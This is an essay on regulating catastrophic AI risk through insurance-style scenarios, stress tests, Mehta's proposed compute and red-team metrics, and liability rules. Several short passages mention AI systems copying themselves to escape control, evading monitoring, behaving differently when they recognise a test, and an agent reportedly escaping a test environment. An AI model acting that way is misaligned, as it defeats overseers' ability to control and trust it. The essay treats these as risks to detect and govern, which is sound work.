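According to Carpenter and colleagues, AI poses a worse problem than disagreement about probability: people can't name all the possible events, let alone give them probabilities. They call this condition deep ambiguity. A gambler, by contrast, may not know a horse's chance of winning but can at least read the list of runners. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

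Their model divides catastrophes into three classes. Observed events have already happened. Imagined events haven't, but somebody has described them in enough detail to estimate the damage. Unimagined events are possible, but nobody has thought of them. An event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but never back, because the model assumes that nobody forgets anything.

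"Dark speculation" means deliberately moving events from the unimagined class to the imagined one. It works in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story about one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, whose ordinary job is to decide what an insurer should charge, estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost.
3. The agency combines these estimates with those for events that have already happened, publishes the story and the new total, and starts on another story.

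The scenario writers and the underwriters work separately. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to believe in it, but an underwriter who did not write the scenario can judge that it would almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

One of their examples is a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers. A useful story includes a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. Here, the AI company could have noticed the terrorist's requests and warned the security services. That detail could be valuable even if the underwriters' figures were badly wrong.

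### The formula and a worked case

The model borrows a standard formula from insurance, the compound Poisson process. The total loss by time t is the sum of the losses from each catastrophe so far:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In a Poisson process, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on when it happens, the expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. With 0.02 events a year, or one every fifty years on average, and an average loss of $500 billion:

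0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion a year

Historical data would be a poor basis for estimating this risk. If such events occur at an average rate of 0.02 a year, the chance of seeing none in twenty years is e^(−0.02 × 20), or about 67%. Most analysts who relied on a twenty-year record would therefore estimate the risk at zero.

Carpenter and colleagues calculate how far an analyst would go wrong by not speculating. Such an analyst still notices some imagined dangers by chance. If π is the share noticed, the error is:

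(π − 1) × rate × average loss

If the whole $10 billion comes from imagined events and the analyst notices 30% of them, the error is −0.7 × $10 billion, so the analyst reports $3 billion.

This formula measures the cost of ignoring events that somebody has already imagined. It leaves out unimagined events, which could bias the $10 billion figure itself. Suppose there is also an unimagined class of catastrophe that would happen once a century on average and cost $1 trillion:

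0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

The true expected loss is then $20 billion, twice the published figure. Better estimates for the imagined events would not reveal the gap. If the next round of scenarios included a fifth of the missing risk, the published figure would rise to $12 billion even though the actual risk had not changed. An investor who followed the figure from year to year could easily mistake that rise for growing danger.

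### How well do the assumptions hold?

The constant rate is doubtful because the chance of a catastrophe may rise if AI systems become more capable every few months, or fall as safeguards improve. Carpenter and colleagues let new kinds of risk appear over time, but each kind then arrives at a steady rate. If the real rate doubled every year from 0.02, it would reach 0.16 in three years, and the expected loss would grow from $10 billion to $80 billion.

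Catastrophes may also come in clusters, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. After one group of attackers discovers a trick, others copy it. If three $500 billion attacks happen in the same year once every 150 years, the average annual cost is the same as for one such attack every 50 years. But an insurer or government that could survive a $500 billion loss might not survive a $1.5 trillion loss.

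The model assumes that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. This is reasonable for car accidents, where claims soon expose a bad estimate. Underwriters have no claims from AI catastrophes to learn from, and if they all read the same reports, they may all be wrong in the same direction. Even a small error matters when the probability is tiny. If the true rate is 0.002 and underwriters choose 0.02, their estimate of the expected loss is ten times too high.

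Details help underwriters estimate how much harm a scenario would cause, but can distort their estimate of its probability. An underwriter estimating how many people an attack would hurt needs to know which subway lines the attacker used. But every added detail makes the exact story less likely. A story with five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the last, has about a 3% chance of happening as written. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge the more detailed version to be more probable. Underwriters would need to estimate the chance of any similar attack on a large city, and the agency would have to define which attacks count as similar.

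Terrorists could also learn from a good scenario if it were published. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the actions people had imagined and choose another. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though investors could not use those. The model is also designed to cover only sudden losses, so it leaves out slow harms such as a gradual loss of human influence over the economy.

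Nobody has yet tested the full process on AI. It would be most useful for making people search for dangers and ways to stop them. An annual loss figure would be its least trustworthy output, although investors could use it in their calculations.

### The Treasury's terrorism scenarios

Insurers have faced a similar problem with terrorism for more than twenty years. Most refused to cover it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 Congress created a programme in which the government pays part of the losses from a very large attack, and cover then became widely available, according to Congressional Research Service (2026). Attempts to find a long-term private solution have had little success, and the programme is due to expire at the end of 2027.

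Since 2017 the US Treasury has asked insurers every year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, and it writes a new scenario each time (Federal Register, 2026). The 2024 scenario described a kind of attack that had never happened in an American city. In it, a car bomb explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium. The Treasury specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and said that contamination would spread about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers then estimated property damage, their customers' lost business and medical costs for workers in the area.

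The 2026 scenario is closer to what an AI scenario might need. In the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists hijack a cargo plane and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. At the same moment, malware they planted earlier disables a large cloud provider across the United States. Each insurer chooses the provider whose failure would cost it most. A quarter of the service returns after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all of it after a week.

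The insurers' estimates add up to about $14.6 billion, based on figures in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Nearly nine-tenths of this comes from the cyberattack and the outage. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and recover it through a surcharge on businesses' insurance. An attack on Newark in the previous year's scenario would have cost insurers about $1.5 billion.

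Insurers can answer these questions without a record of similar attacks because the Treasury supplies the physical facts. It tells them, for instance, that every building within 100 metres of the Ashburn explosion is destroyed and that buildings 300 to 500 metres away lose a quarter of their value. The insurers know which of those buildings they cover and for how much, and they don't have to say how likely the attack is.

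A regulator could write an AI scenario the same way, by replacing the terrorists' malware with an attack by an AI system and leaving most of the Ashburn calculation unchanged. But policy limits cap only the insurers' losses. The harm to everyone else has no ceiling, and insurers' answers would leave out much of it.

Under the Ashburn scenario, insurers must also leave out legal liability and fines. The Treasury has asked about liability only once, in 2020, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. But an AI developer might own none of the damaged buildings, so lawsuits and fines could make up most of its loss. Treasury-style instructions would leave out the losses that matter most to its shareholders, unless the regulator specified the court's award as precisely as the Treasury now specifies the explosion.

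The choice of attack affects the estimated loss more than any insurer's skill does. Claims Journal's *Actuaries Estimate Cost of Terrorist Attacks on Cities* (2006) reports an estimate of $778 billion in insured losses from the worst nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological attack that actuaries modelled on New York. That is more than fifty times the Ashburn figure and nearly eight times the $100 billion at which the federal programme stops paying. A regulator could likewise make a dangerous AI industry look safe by choosing a mild scenario.

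The Treasury uses the answers mainly to check how its own programme would cope. Insurers still have to price terrorism cover, and they earned about $64 billion from it between 2003 and 2025, excluding insurers owned by their customers. They have set these prices without reliable probabilities, but the government has promised to share the largest losses.

The Treasury's insurance office has also tried to add probabilities for cyberattacks. It ran a commercial model 10,000 times on an artificial set of policies that resembled real ones. The results include an average yearly loss and the loss to expect once in a given number of years, up to a thousand. These look like the figures investors would want for AI, but if a modeller assumes that a certain attack is ten times rarer than it really is, all 10,000 runs will include that error.

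### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, uses scenarios to limit how much its insurers can lose. These insurers are syndicates, groups of investors who back insurance policies together. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists scenarios that every syndicate must respond to, including storms, earthquakes, terrorism and cyberattacks. Each syndicate must also write two of its own about large possible losses that the list misses.

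In most of the scenarios, a syndicate's planned losses must not exceed 80% of its capital plus expected profit, or 30% after other insurers have paid their share, according to Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026). Suppose a syndicate has £400 million of capital and expects £50 million of profit. Its limits are:

Before reinsurance: 0.80 × £450 million = £360 million

After reinsurance: 0.30 × £450 million = £135 million

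If a cloud outage would cost a Lloyd's syndicate £300 million before reinsurance and £180 million after, and this exceeds the limit Lloyd's sets, the syndicate has to buy more reinsurance or sell fewer policies. The limit doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely the outage is. An AI regulator could borrow this idea, since it would be easier to agree that a developer must be able to survive a certain event than to agree on the event's probability. However, Lloyd's limits protect syndicates and their customers from insolvency. A syndicate can reduce its loss by selling fewer policies without making the disaster less likely.

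The two scenarios that syndicates write themselves are a simple way to look for dangers missing from the central list. From 2027 syndicates must also describe those events in a separate form, which makes it easier for Lloyd's to see what worries them. Syndicates with their own approved risk models don't have to apply the loss limits to these two scenarios, so they have less reason to choose mild ones.

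Separately from its compulsory set, Lloyd's also publishes research scenarios with Cambridge University. It values these for creative thinking rather than accurate prediction. Keeping the two sets separate is sensible, because a writer who knows that a scenario will restrict somebody's business has to defend every detail and may avoid the strangest possibilities.

### Working backwards from a failure

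A reverse stress test avoids the question of probability in another way, by starting from a fixed result. When the ECB used one in 2026, it asked each bank which geopolitical events could lower its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, but the bank didn't have to say how likely those events were.

An AI developer could start by assuming it had become insolvent, then work out what could have caused it. If a $100 billion loss would be enough, its managers might find that a court award, a nine-month ban on its main model, or a rival stealing the model and selling it cheaply could each cause one. They could then look for what the three events have in common. If poor security made all of them more likely, better security would be worth paying for even if nobody could estimate how likely each one was.

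This method also helps with unimagined events, because many causes can have the same effect. A developer can prepare to withdraw a model from every customer within an hour without knowing why it might have to. The developer would then be ready for a flaw nobody had predicted, provided that withdrawing the model was enough to stop the harm.

But a test that starts from the developer's insolvency would give its managers no reason to study harms larger than the one that bankrupts the company. A $100 billion accident and a $20 trillion catastrophe would both do that. A regulator could instead start from harm to the public, for example by asking the developer to explain how its model could contribute to 10,000 deaths and which safeguards would all have to fail first.

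The answer would depend on whether the safeguards could fail together. If each of three safeguards has a 10% chance of failing and they are independent, all three will fail once in 1,000 attempts:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If one trick defeats all three safeguards, the chance is 1 in 10. Engineers can test whether one trick can do this by attacking the safeguards, which is easier than estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A reverse test still depends on people's imagination to trace the causes, and a developer that must name its own weaknesses may prefer to name ones it has already fixed.

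### Scenarios from public bodies

Several public bodies have written AI scenarios. Britain's Government Office for Science produced five for 2030. In one, powerful, unpredictable models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse, and in another AI falls short of expectations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out four scenarios to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

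Kerbl also has four scenarios, written for financial supervisors. In these, AI improves moderately, improves very fast, reaches or exceeds human ability in every economically important task, or fails to earn back what investors have spent on it. In the fast scenario, companies fail and workers lose their jobs, so banks lose money on loans. Kerbl assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and thinks governing AI of human ability or greater is outside the main job of financial stability bodies.

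These scenarios help officials prepare for different futures, but a company could not calculate a loss from most of them. They resemble a climate scenario at its first step, when the writers have decided what governments do but nobody has worked out carbon prices, temperatures and national output. "Progress accelerates" would have to become something like a cloud outage of a stated length, a number of infected people, or an order that keeps a model off the market for six months. The scenarios also tend to describe how AI might develop, while a stress test needs to describe a particular disaster.

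No public body has yet published a shared set of AI scenarios with figures for every country and year, as the NGFS did for climate change. That may be for the best, because there would be little evidence to support the figures. A falsely precise set would have the weaknesses of the climate scenarios with less science behind it.

### Can scenarios keep up?

Established scenarios change slowly. In 2022 the cyber-risk company CyberCube designed three scenarios for Lloyd's, covering a power outage, widespread malware and a cloud outage, according to CIR Magazine's *CyberCube launches three scenarios for Lloyd's RDS*. Lloyd's list of cyber scenarios still covered the same three themes in 2026. Scenarios on new subjects also take time to develop. In January 2026 a panel of insurers was still working on scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop", and was struggling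 to classify industries consistently, according to the association for insurers at Lloyd's (LMA, 2026).

Advances in AI can make a scenario out of date much faster. Kerbl's fast scenario, written in 2025, included autonomous agents that could do a broad range of mental work. The Bank of England was warning about the spread of such agents by November 2026.

Lloyd's updates its list slowly, but this is less of a problem than it looks because some parts of a scenario go out of date faster than others. A week without cloud services costs a shop about the same whether a person or an AI system caused the outage. Estimates of who could carry out an attack, how often, and against how many targets at once need revising much more often. A regulator could keep the description of the damage for several years and ask experts for new probabilities every few months, or whenever a new model passed a test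 that earlier ones had failed.

Even then, the probabilities would be out of date by the time they were published. If the real chance of an attack doubled every six months and each round of estimates took six months to finish, every figure would be half the true one when published. The regulator could allow for this by testing companies against abilities that models were likely to have a year later, but it would then have to defend a forecast that experts disagree about. For a disaster in which people lose control of an AI system, the regulator might have to revise the description of the damage as often as the probability, because both would depend on what the newest systems could do.

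## How would a scenario regime for AI developers work, and what would give it force?

A regulator could write a usable scenario about a familiar kind of disaster, such as a long cloud outage, by describing the damage without estimating its probability. It would then have to decide which companies must respond, who checks their answers and what happens after a bad result. The last decision matters most, since publishing the results would change little by itself. If the law made developers liable for the harm and required them to insure against it, they would bear much of the cost of a disaster. Mandatory safeguards and limits on training could prevent disasters but wouldn't compensate victims.

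### From the scenario to the published result

The regulator should write the main scenario and give it to every developer, because a company that writes its own can choose a mild one. Each developer could add two more, as insurers at Lloyd's do, to cover dangers the regulator missed.

Few companies would take part, and Mehta would base their duties on the abilities and reach of their systems. The strictest rules would apply to developers whose failure would do damage throughout the AI industry, and to large suppliers of computing power. Small projects would have little paperwork.

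Each developer would report both the harm to other people and the loss to its own shareholders, so that anyone could see the difference. Developers should not have to estimate everything themselves. A developer knows who can copy its models and how quickly it would notice a theft, but it knows little about what an outage costs a hospital. The regulator could supply the costs to others, as the US Treasury supplies the physical damage in its terrorism scenarios. This would also prevent some of the disagreement between firms seen in the climate exercises.

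Someone would have to check the developers' answers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agency receiving such reports must be independent and able to keep secrets, understand the technology and act on what it learns. It would also need access to the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators inside the company access comparable to its own risk teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how much of the company's research AI does. A regulator could ask every developer for the same access. Under a voluntary plan, a company can end the access when it becomes inconvenient.

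Kolt and colleagues would give governments the details of how companies train and use their models. Independent experts, and developers that share their own information, would see test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards. Investors need less technical detail, but they need results for each named company, which the European climate exercises did not give them.

### Mehta's reporting channels

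Mehta's plan covers models that developers use inside their own companies. Developers often use their most capable models there first, and few rules apply to them.

Anyone who tests such a model, whether an employee, a hired outsider, an independent researcher or a government laboratory, could report a problem to a central coordinator. The reports would cover four subjects:

- dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons
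- signs that a model is escaping control, for example by copying itself or avoiding oversight
- security failures, such as theft or sabotage
- flaws in a model's aims, such as a hidden instruction to misbehave

The coordinator would judge how serious each report was and send it to a standing group of specialists. Separate groups would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would agree in advance what to do, such as cutting a system off from the network, so that nobody had to work out during an emergency who was responsible. Developers' staff could serve in rotation but would have to step aside from some cases.

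The coordinator would also look for weaknesses that companies share. If several rely on the same cloud provider, training data or software tools, one fault could affect them all.

### Three measures and a worked example

Mehta would decide how tightly to control each model by using three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how far the damage could spread if the model misbehaved:

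ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy. R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R each run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

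An hour of testing counts in full only if the tester is independent of the developer and can examine the model's inner workings. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also scored from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta applies the measures to an invented "Model X", a research assistant that about 400 people use inside a large developer. It can use many tools, and it writes to a system that feeds the company's products. The inputs are uncertain, so Mehta calculates a best estimate and a cautious one:

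Best estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

Cautious estimate: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵. Mehta uses the cautious estimate, so a developer that reveals less faces tighter controls.

Uncertainty about Model X's reach affects the result more than the developer's incomplete disclosure about the model's tools, which Mehta blames. If the regulator knew that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the cautious estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵. If it instead knew that reach was exactly 0.15, the estimate would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and Model X would leave the strictest tier.

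Testing produces a second problem for the developer:

| Testers | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outsiders | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum in the strictest tier is 1,000, so Model X is 412 short. The developer's own team would need another 1,373 hours to close the gap. The government institute could do it in 1,030 hours with its present access, or in 412 with full access. The formula therefore rewards a developer for opening its models to outsiders, although Mehta stresses that the weights are placeholders.

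Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The regulator would restrict the model's network connections and stop it from writing to the company's software until an independent audit. The developer could not give it more users or tools, and outsiders would have to test it before the regulator reconsidered.

A and R are measured relative to the industry's leaders, which creates two problems that a pilot would need to fix. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, Model X's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, although the model would be no safer. Relative scores also can't show whether the whole industry is becoming more dangerous, so a regulator would need a fixed scale as well.

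Computing power can also be misleading. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the state of the art. A model that used 10²⁶ operations would have an ECAR of only 2.1 × 10²⁵, given Model X's cautious figures for autonomy and reach. A model more capable than Model X could therefore face looser controls. Mehta's formula uses "effective" compute, which could include an allowance for more efficient training, but someone would have to estimate it.

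### Tighter rules when capabilities surge

Bank regulators can require more capital during a credit boom, and they watch how fast lending grows relative to the economy. Mehta proposes a similar indicator for AI, the Capability Surge Index. It would track how fast ECAR was rising at the leading developers, whether models had crossed danger thresholds set in advance, and how quickly models were improving at tasks they carry out alone. If the index rose, the regulator would have to decide whether to tighten the rules and explain its decision in public.

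A surge of this kind happened in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's models predict text. The score they used, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A regulator that looked at the latest three months would have seen the full acceleration three months after it began. One that averaged the past year would have seen much less:

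(9 × 0.022 + 3 × 0.156) / 12 = 0.056 a year

That is only two and a half times the old rate, so Mehta wants to measure change over periods of weeks to a few quarters.

Mehta would also relax the rules when progress slowed, partly because politicians are more likely to keep a system that sometimes loosens. The banking comparison is weak here. Regulators let banks draw on their extra capital in a downturn to absorb losses and keep lending, but slower progress doesn't make an existing dangerous model safer.

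### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over the score that Cotra and Denain analysed, which shows how hard it is to agree on a common measure. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of one. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

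On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and suggested that all developers use the measure. He proposed limits that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed shared limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

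Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores, but objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his comparison of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

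Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily stay within the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He still thinks the measure is useful for tracking one company's progress, even if nobody can yet use it to compare companies.

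Comparison between companies is difficult partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are:

12 tokens: 12 / 12 = 1.00

16 tokens: 12 / 16 = 0.75

The second model looks better and would reach a limit sooner. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a simple limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to object, but Kaplan's strongest examples compare OpenAI's models with each other, where that interest is irrelevant.

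Dividing the loss by the number of characters would correct for differences in how models split text into tokens, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI tested on its own private code. If it published that code, developers could train on it and improve their scores without improving their models. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a set of text secret and running the test itself inside each company.

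Kaplan would add measures of how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but each needs an agreed test, and Anthropic's score of overall ability is internal.

Laws that use computing power as a threshold have the same problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that these laws are based on the assumption that progress comes from enlarging the first stage of training, when companies were finding other ways to improve. He also cited growing evidence that the first stage was reaching its limits, but OpenAI's 2026 scores contradict this. His warning about the laws still holds because companies can improve a model in either stage.

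### Where the comparison with banking breaks

A better measure would not remove the differences from banking that Mehta lists, including the missing balance sheet, the faster pace of change, the lack of a lender of last resort and the lack of market discipline. A bank's lenders and trading partners continually adjust the prices they charge it as its risk changes, but Mehta sees no such market for an AI developer's risk. Anthropic has since gained a daily share price, but it reflects only what shareholders expect to lose.

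Without a lender of last resort, an AI regime must rely more on prevention than bank regulation does. Trusting a low risk score is also more dangerous than it is in banking.

### A stolen model and a week of outages

Suppose a regulator gives this scenario to a developer whose shares are worth $50 billion. Criminals bribe an employee and copy the developer's best model. They remove its safeguards, and three months later they use it to shut down a large cloud provider for a week. All the figures are invented.

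The regulator supplies the harm to other people. On average, 200,000 businesses lose $300,000 each:

200,000 × $300,000 = $60 billion

Households, hospitals and public services lose another $20 billion, which brings the total to $80 billion.

The developer has to explain how the theft could succeed. If thieves need ten hours to copy the model and the developer's alarm takes a day to alert anyone, they will finish before staff know about it. If the developer slows its outgoing connections so that copying takes two days, staff have time to stop them. Withdrawing the model from customers after the theft wouldn't stop the thieves, because they would be running their own copy. The developer can still warn cloud providers, but most of its useful safeguards have to work before the copying is finished.

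The regulator must also specify what the courts decide, because a developer left to choose would probably assume that only the criminals were liable. The regulator could ask for results under several possible damages awards against the developer. In each case, the developer also loses $6 billion of profit while it suspends its service and repairs its security. It has $30 billion in cash and other assets available to pay claims, and the rest of its market value would disappear in a bankruptcy.

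| | Courts award nothing | Courts award a quarter of the harm | Courts award all of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other people | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Court award | $0 | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Amount victims receive | $0 | $20 billion | $24 billion |
| Harm left with victims | $80 billion | $60 billion | $56 billion |
| Loss to shareholders | $6 billion | $26 billion | $50 billion |

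If the developer is liable for a quarter of the harm rather than none of it, the victims receive $20 billion. Quadrupling the award to $80 billion gives them only $4 billion more, because the developer runs out of money. At this scale, the law on who must pay can matter more than the developer's resources. A much larger catastrophe would exhaust those resources under almost any rule that made the developer pay.

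### What could follow from a bad result

Suppose there is a 1% chance of this theft and outage each year, and the developer could halve it by spending $300 million a year on security. The upgrade would reduce the expected harm to other people by:

0.005 × $80 billion = $400 million a year

Shareholders would save much less:

No award: 0.005 × $6 billion = $30 million a year

Award of a quarter: 0.005 × $26 billion = $130 million a year

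Award of all the harm: 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million a year

They would refuse the upgrade in every case. The table compares what the regulator could do about this. The courts make the developer pay a quarter of the harm, except where the table gives another figure. Insurers can check the developer's security and charge exactly the average cost of claims.

| Consequence of the result | Does the developer upgrade? | Expected harm per year | Part paid by the developer or its insurer | Part left with victims |
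|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | No | $800 million | $200 million | $600 million |
| Required insurance, liability for a quarter | No | $800 million | $200 million | $600 million |
| Required insurance, liability for all | Yes | $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
| Required safeguard | Yes | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Ban on training the model | No model to protect | $0 | $0 | $0 |

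Publication could work better than the table suggests if customers responded to the results. The upgrade costs shareholders $170 million a year more than it saves them, so a developer would buy it if it expected to lose more profit than that by refusing. A published result could also help victims in court by showing that the company knew about the danger and refused a safeguard. But this gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its estimates low, so the regulator would have to check those estimates carefully.

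Required insurance works only if the developer is liable for the harm, because the insurer covers only what its customer owes. If the developer must insure against all $80 billion of harm, the upgrade cuts its yearly premium from $800 million to $400 million, which easily covers the upgrade's cost. Insurers might refuse to sell one company that much cover. A government could share the largest losses, as the US government does for terrorism, but taxpayers would then carry part of the risk and developers would have less reason to reduce it.

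A regulator could require collateral instead. Suppose the developer must set aside $20 billion in government bonds to pay claims, and its investors want a return 5 percentage points higher than the bonds pay. The requirement then costs $1 billion a year:

0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion

A collateral requirement gives the developer no reason to buy the upgrade if it stays at $20 billion afterwards. If the regulator would lower the requirement to $12 billion, the developer would spend $300 million on the upgrade and save $400 million a year. Collateral also needs a law that makes the developer liable, because without one the victims could never claim it.

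Required safeguards make the developer pay for prevention, but victims still bear most of the remaining harm. The regulator doesn't need a court, an insurer or an exact probability to require them, but it does need to know which safeguards work. Mehta's controls on Model X are an example.

Limits can prevent harm that no available safeguard would stop. In this scenario, the limit would have to apply to training, because criminals could steal a trained model before its release. Society would lose the model's benefits, and the developer would lose its profits. If a six-month delay cost the developer $3 billion and the regulator would lift the limit after a $300 million upgrade, the developer would have a strong reason to upgrade.

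A company that stops alone also risks losing business to its rivals. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. A limit that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage.

Only liability backed by insurance or collateral would make the developer pay for the harm itself, and no insurer or collateral could cover $20 trillion. A regulator worried about disasters that large would have to rely on safeguards and limits.

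### Gaming and false assurance

Banks have gamed their capital rules by choosing favourable assumptions about how risky their assets are. The rules now set a floor, so a bank's own figure cannot count as less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta similarly proposes publishing standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, making developers disclose both their own and the standard ECAR, and letting auditors penalise false reports. But a regulator could not simply copy the bank floor, because counting only 72.5% of Model X's cautious ECAR would lower it from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ and take the model out of the strictest tier.

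Developers could also inflate their testing hours by repeating old tests, so Mehta would discount repeated work. They might rush to pass a milestone before stricter rules arrived, so Mehta would tighten the rules gradually. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and a good score may therefore not predict their behaviour in ordinary use.

Mehta concedes that the measures are "estimates layered on estimates" but answers the charge of false assurance by saying that exercises would test them before anyone relied on them. In one exercise, a team would play an employee stealing a model while others tried to respond. Such a drill can show how long a company takes to notice a theft and contain the damage, but not whether 1,000 hours of testing is enough to make a model safe, so the reply is weaker for measures like testing hours. A regulator could reasonably begin with drills and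 required safeguards, and wait for better evidence before using a combined score to relax any control.

### Capture and abuse of power

A few rich companies employ many of the people who understand AI systems. These companies could influence their regulator through lobbying and job offers. Mehta recommends that officials wait before taking a job with a developer, disclose private meetings and have their own technical experts. The regulator also needs a secure budget, which the supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lacked.

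Large developers might welcome expensive rules that kept out smaller rivals. To counter this, Mehta would give small companies lighter duties and free compliance tools. Lighter duties work less well for collateral, because a small company whose stolen model could do $80 billion of harm poses the same danger as a large one. A regulator may have to choose between more competition and full cover for victims.

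The government might also misuse the system. Officials who receive confidential reports could spy on a company's technology, demand secret access to its models or punish it for political reasons. Mehta suggests limiting by law how officials may use the reports, reducing the collection of sensitive data, allowing appeals to the courts, and ending the system unless legislators renew it. Mehta still counts abuse as a serious limitation of any central coordinator. This danger also exists without such a system, since the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 with no public framework of this kind in place. Published criteria and a right of appeal would give developers more protection than they had then.

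### Secrets, borders and legal authority

A published scenario could help criminals if it described how to steal a model or attack a cloud provider. Investors don't need those details, so the regulator could publish the length of the outage, the harm, the court award and the developer's loss, and share the method of attack only with people who could prevent it. Separating the two won't always be easy, because, as Kolt and colleagues note, information about a safeguard can also reveal how a model works.

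Developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Mehta thinks full international agreement is unrealistic, but that shared minimum standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would discourage most moves. Each jurisdiction could also apply its rules to any company that sells there, so a developer that left would still have to comply or lose its customers there. This would have little effect on a developer that didn't need those customers, or on anyone who had already stolen a model.

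The American version of Mehta's system also lacks legal authority. Mehta would send reports to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and have the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluate them. Neither can force companies to report AI incidents, and CAISI currently favours innovation. Mehta would therefore start with a voluntary pilot, which legislators could later use as a model for a law.

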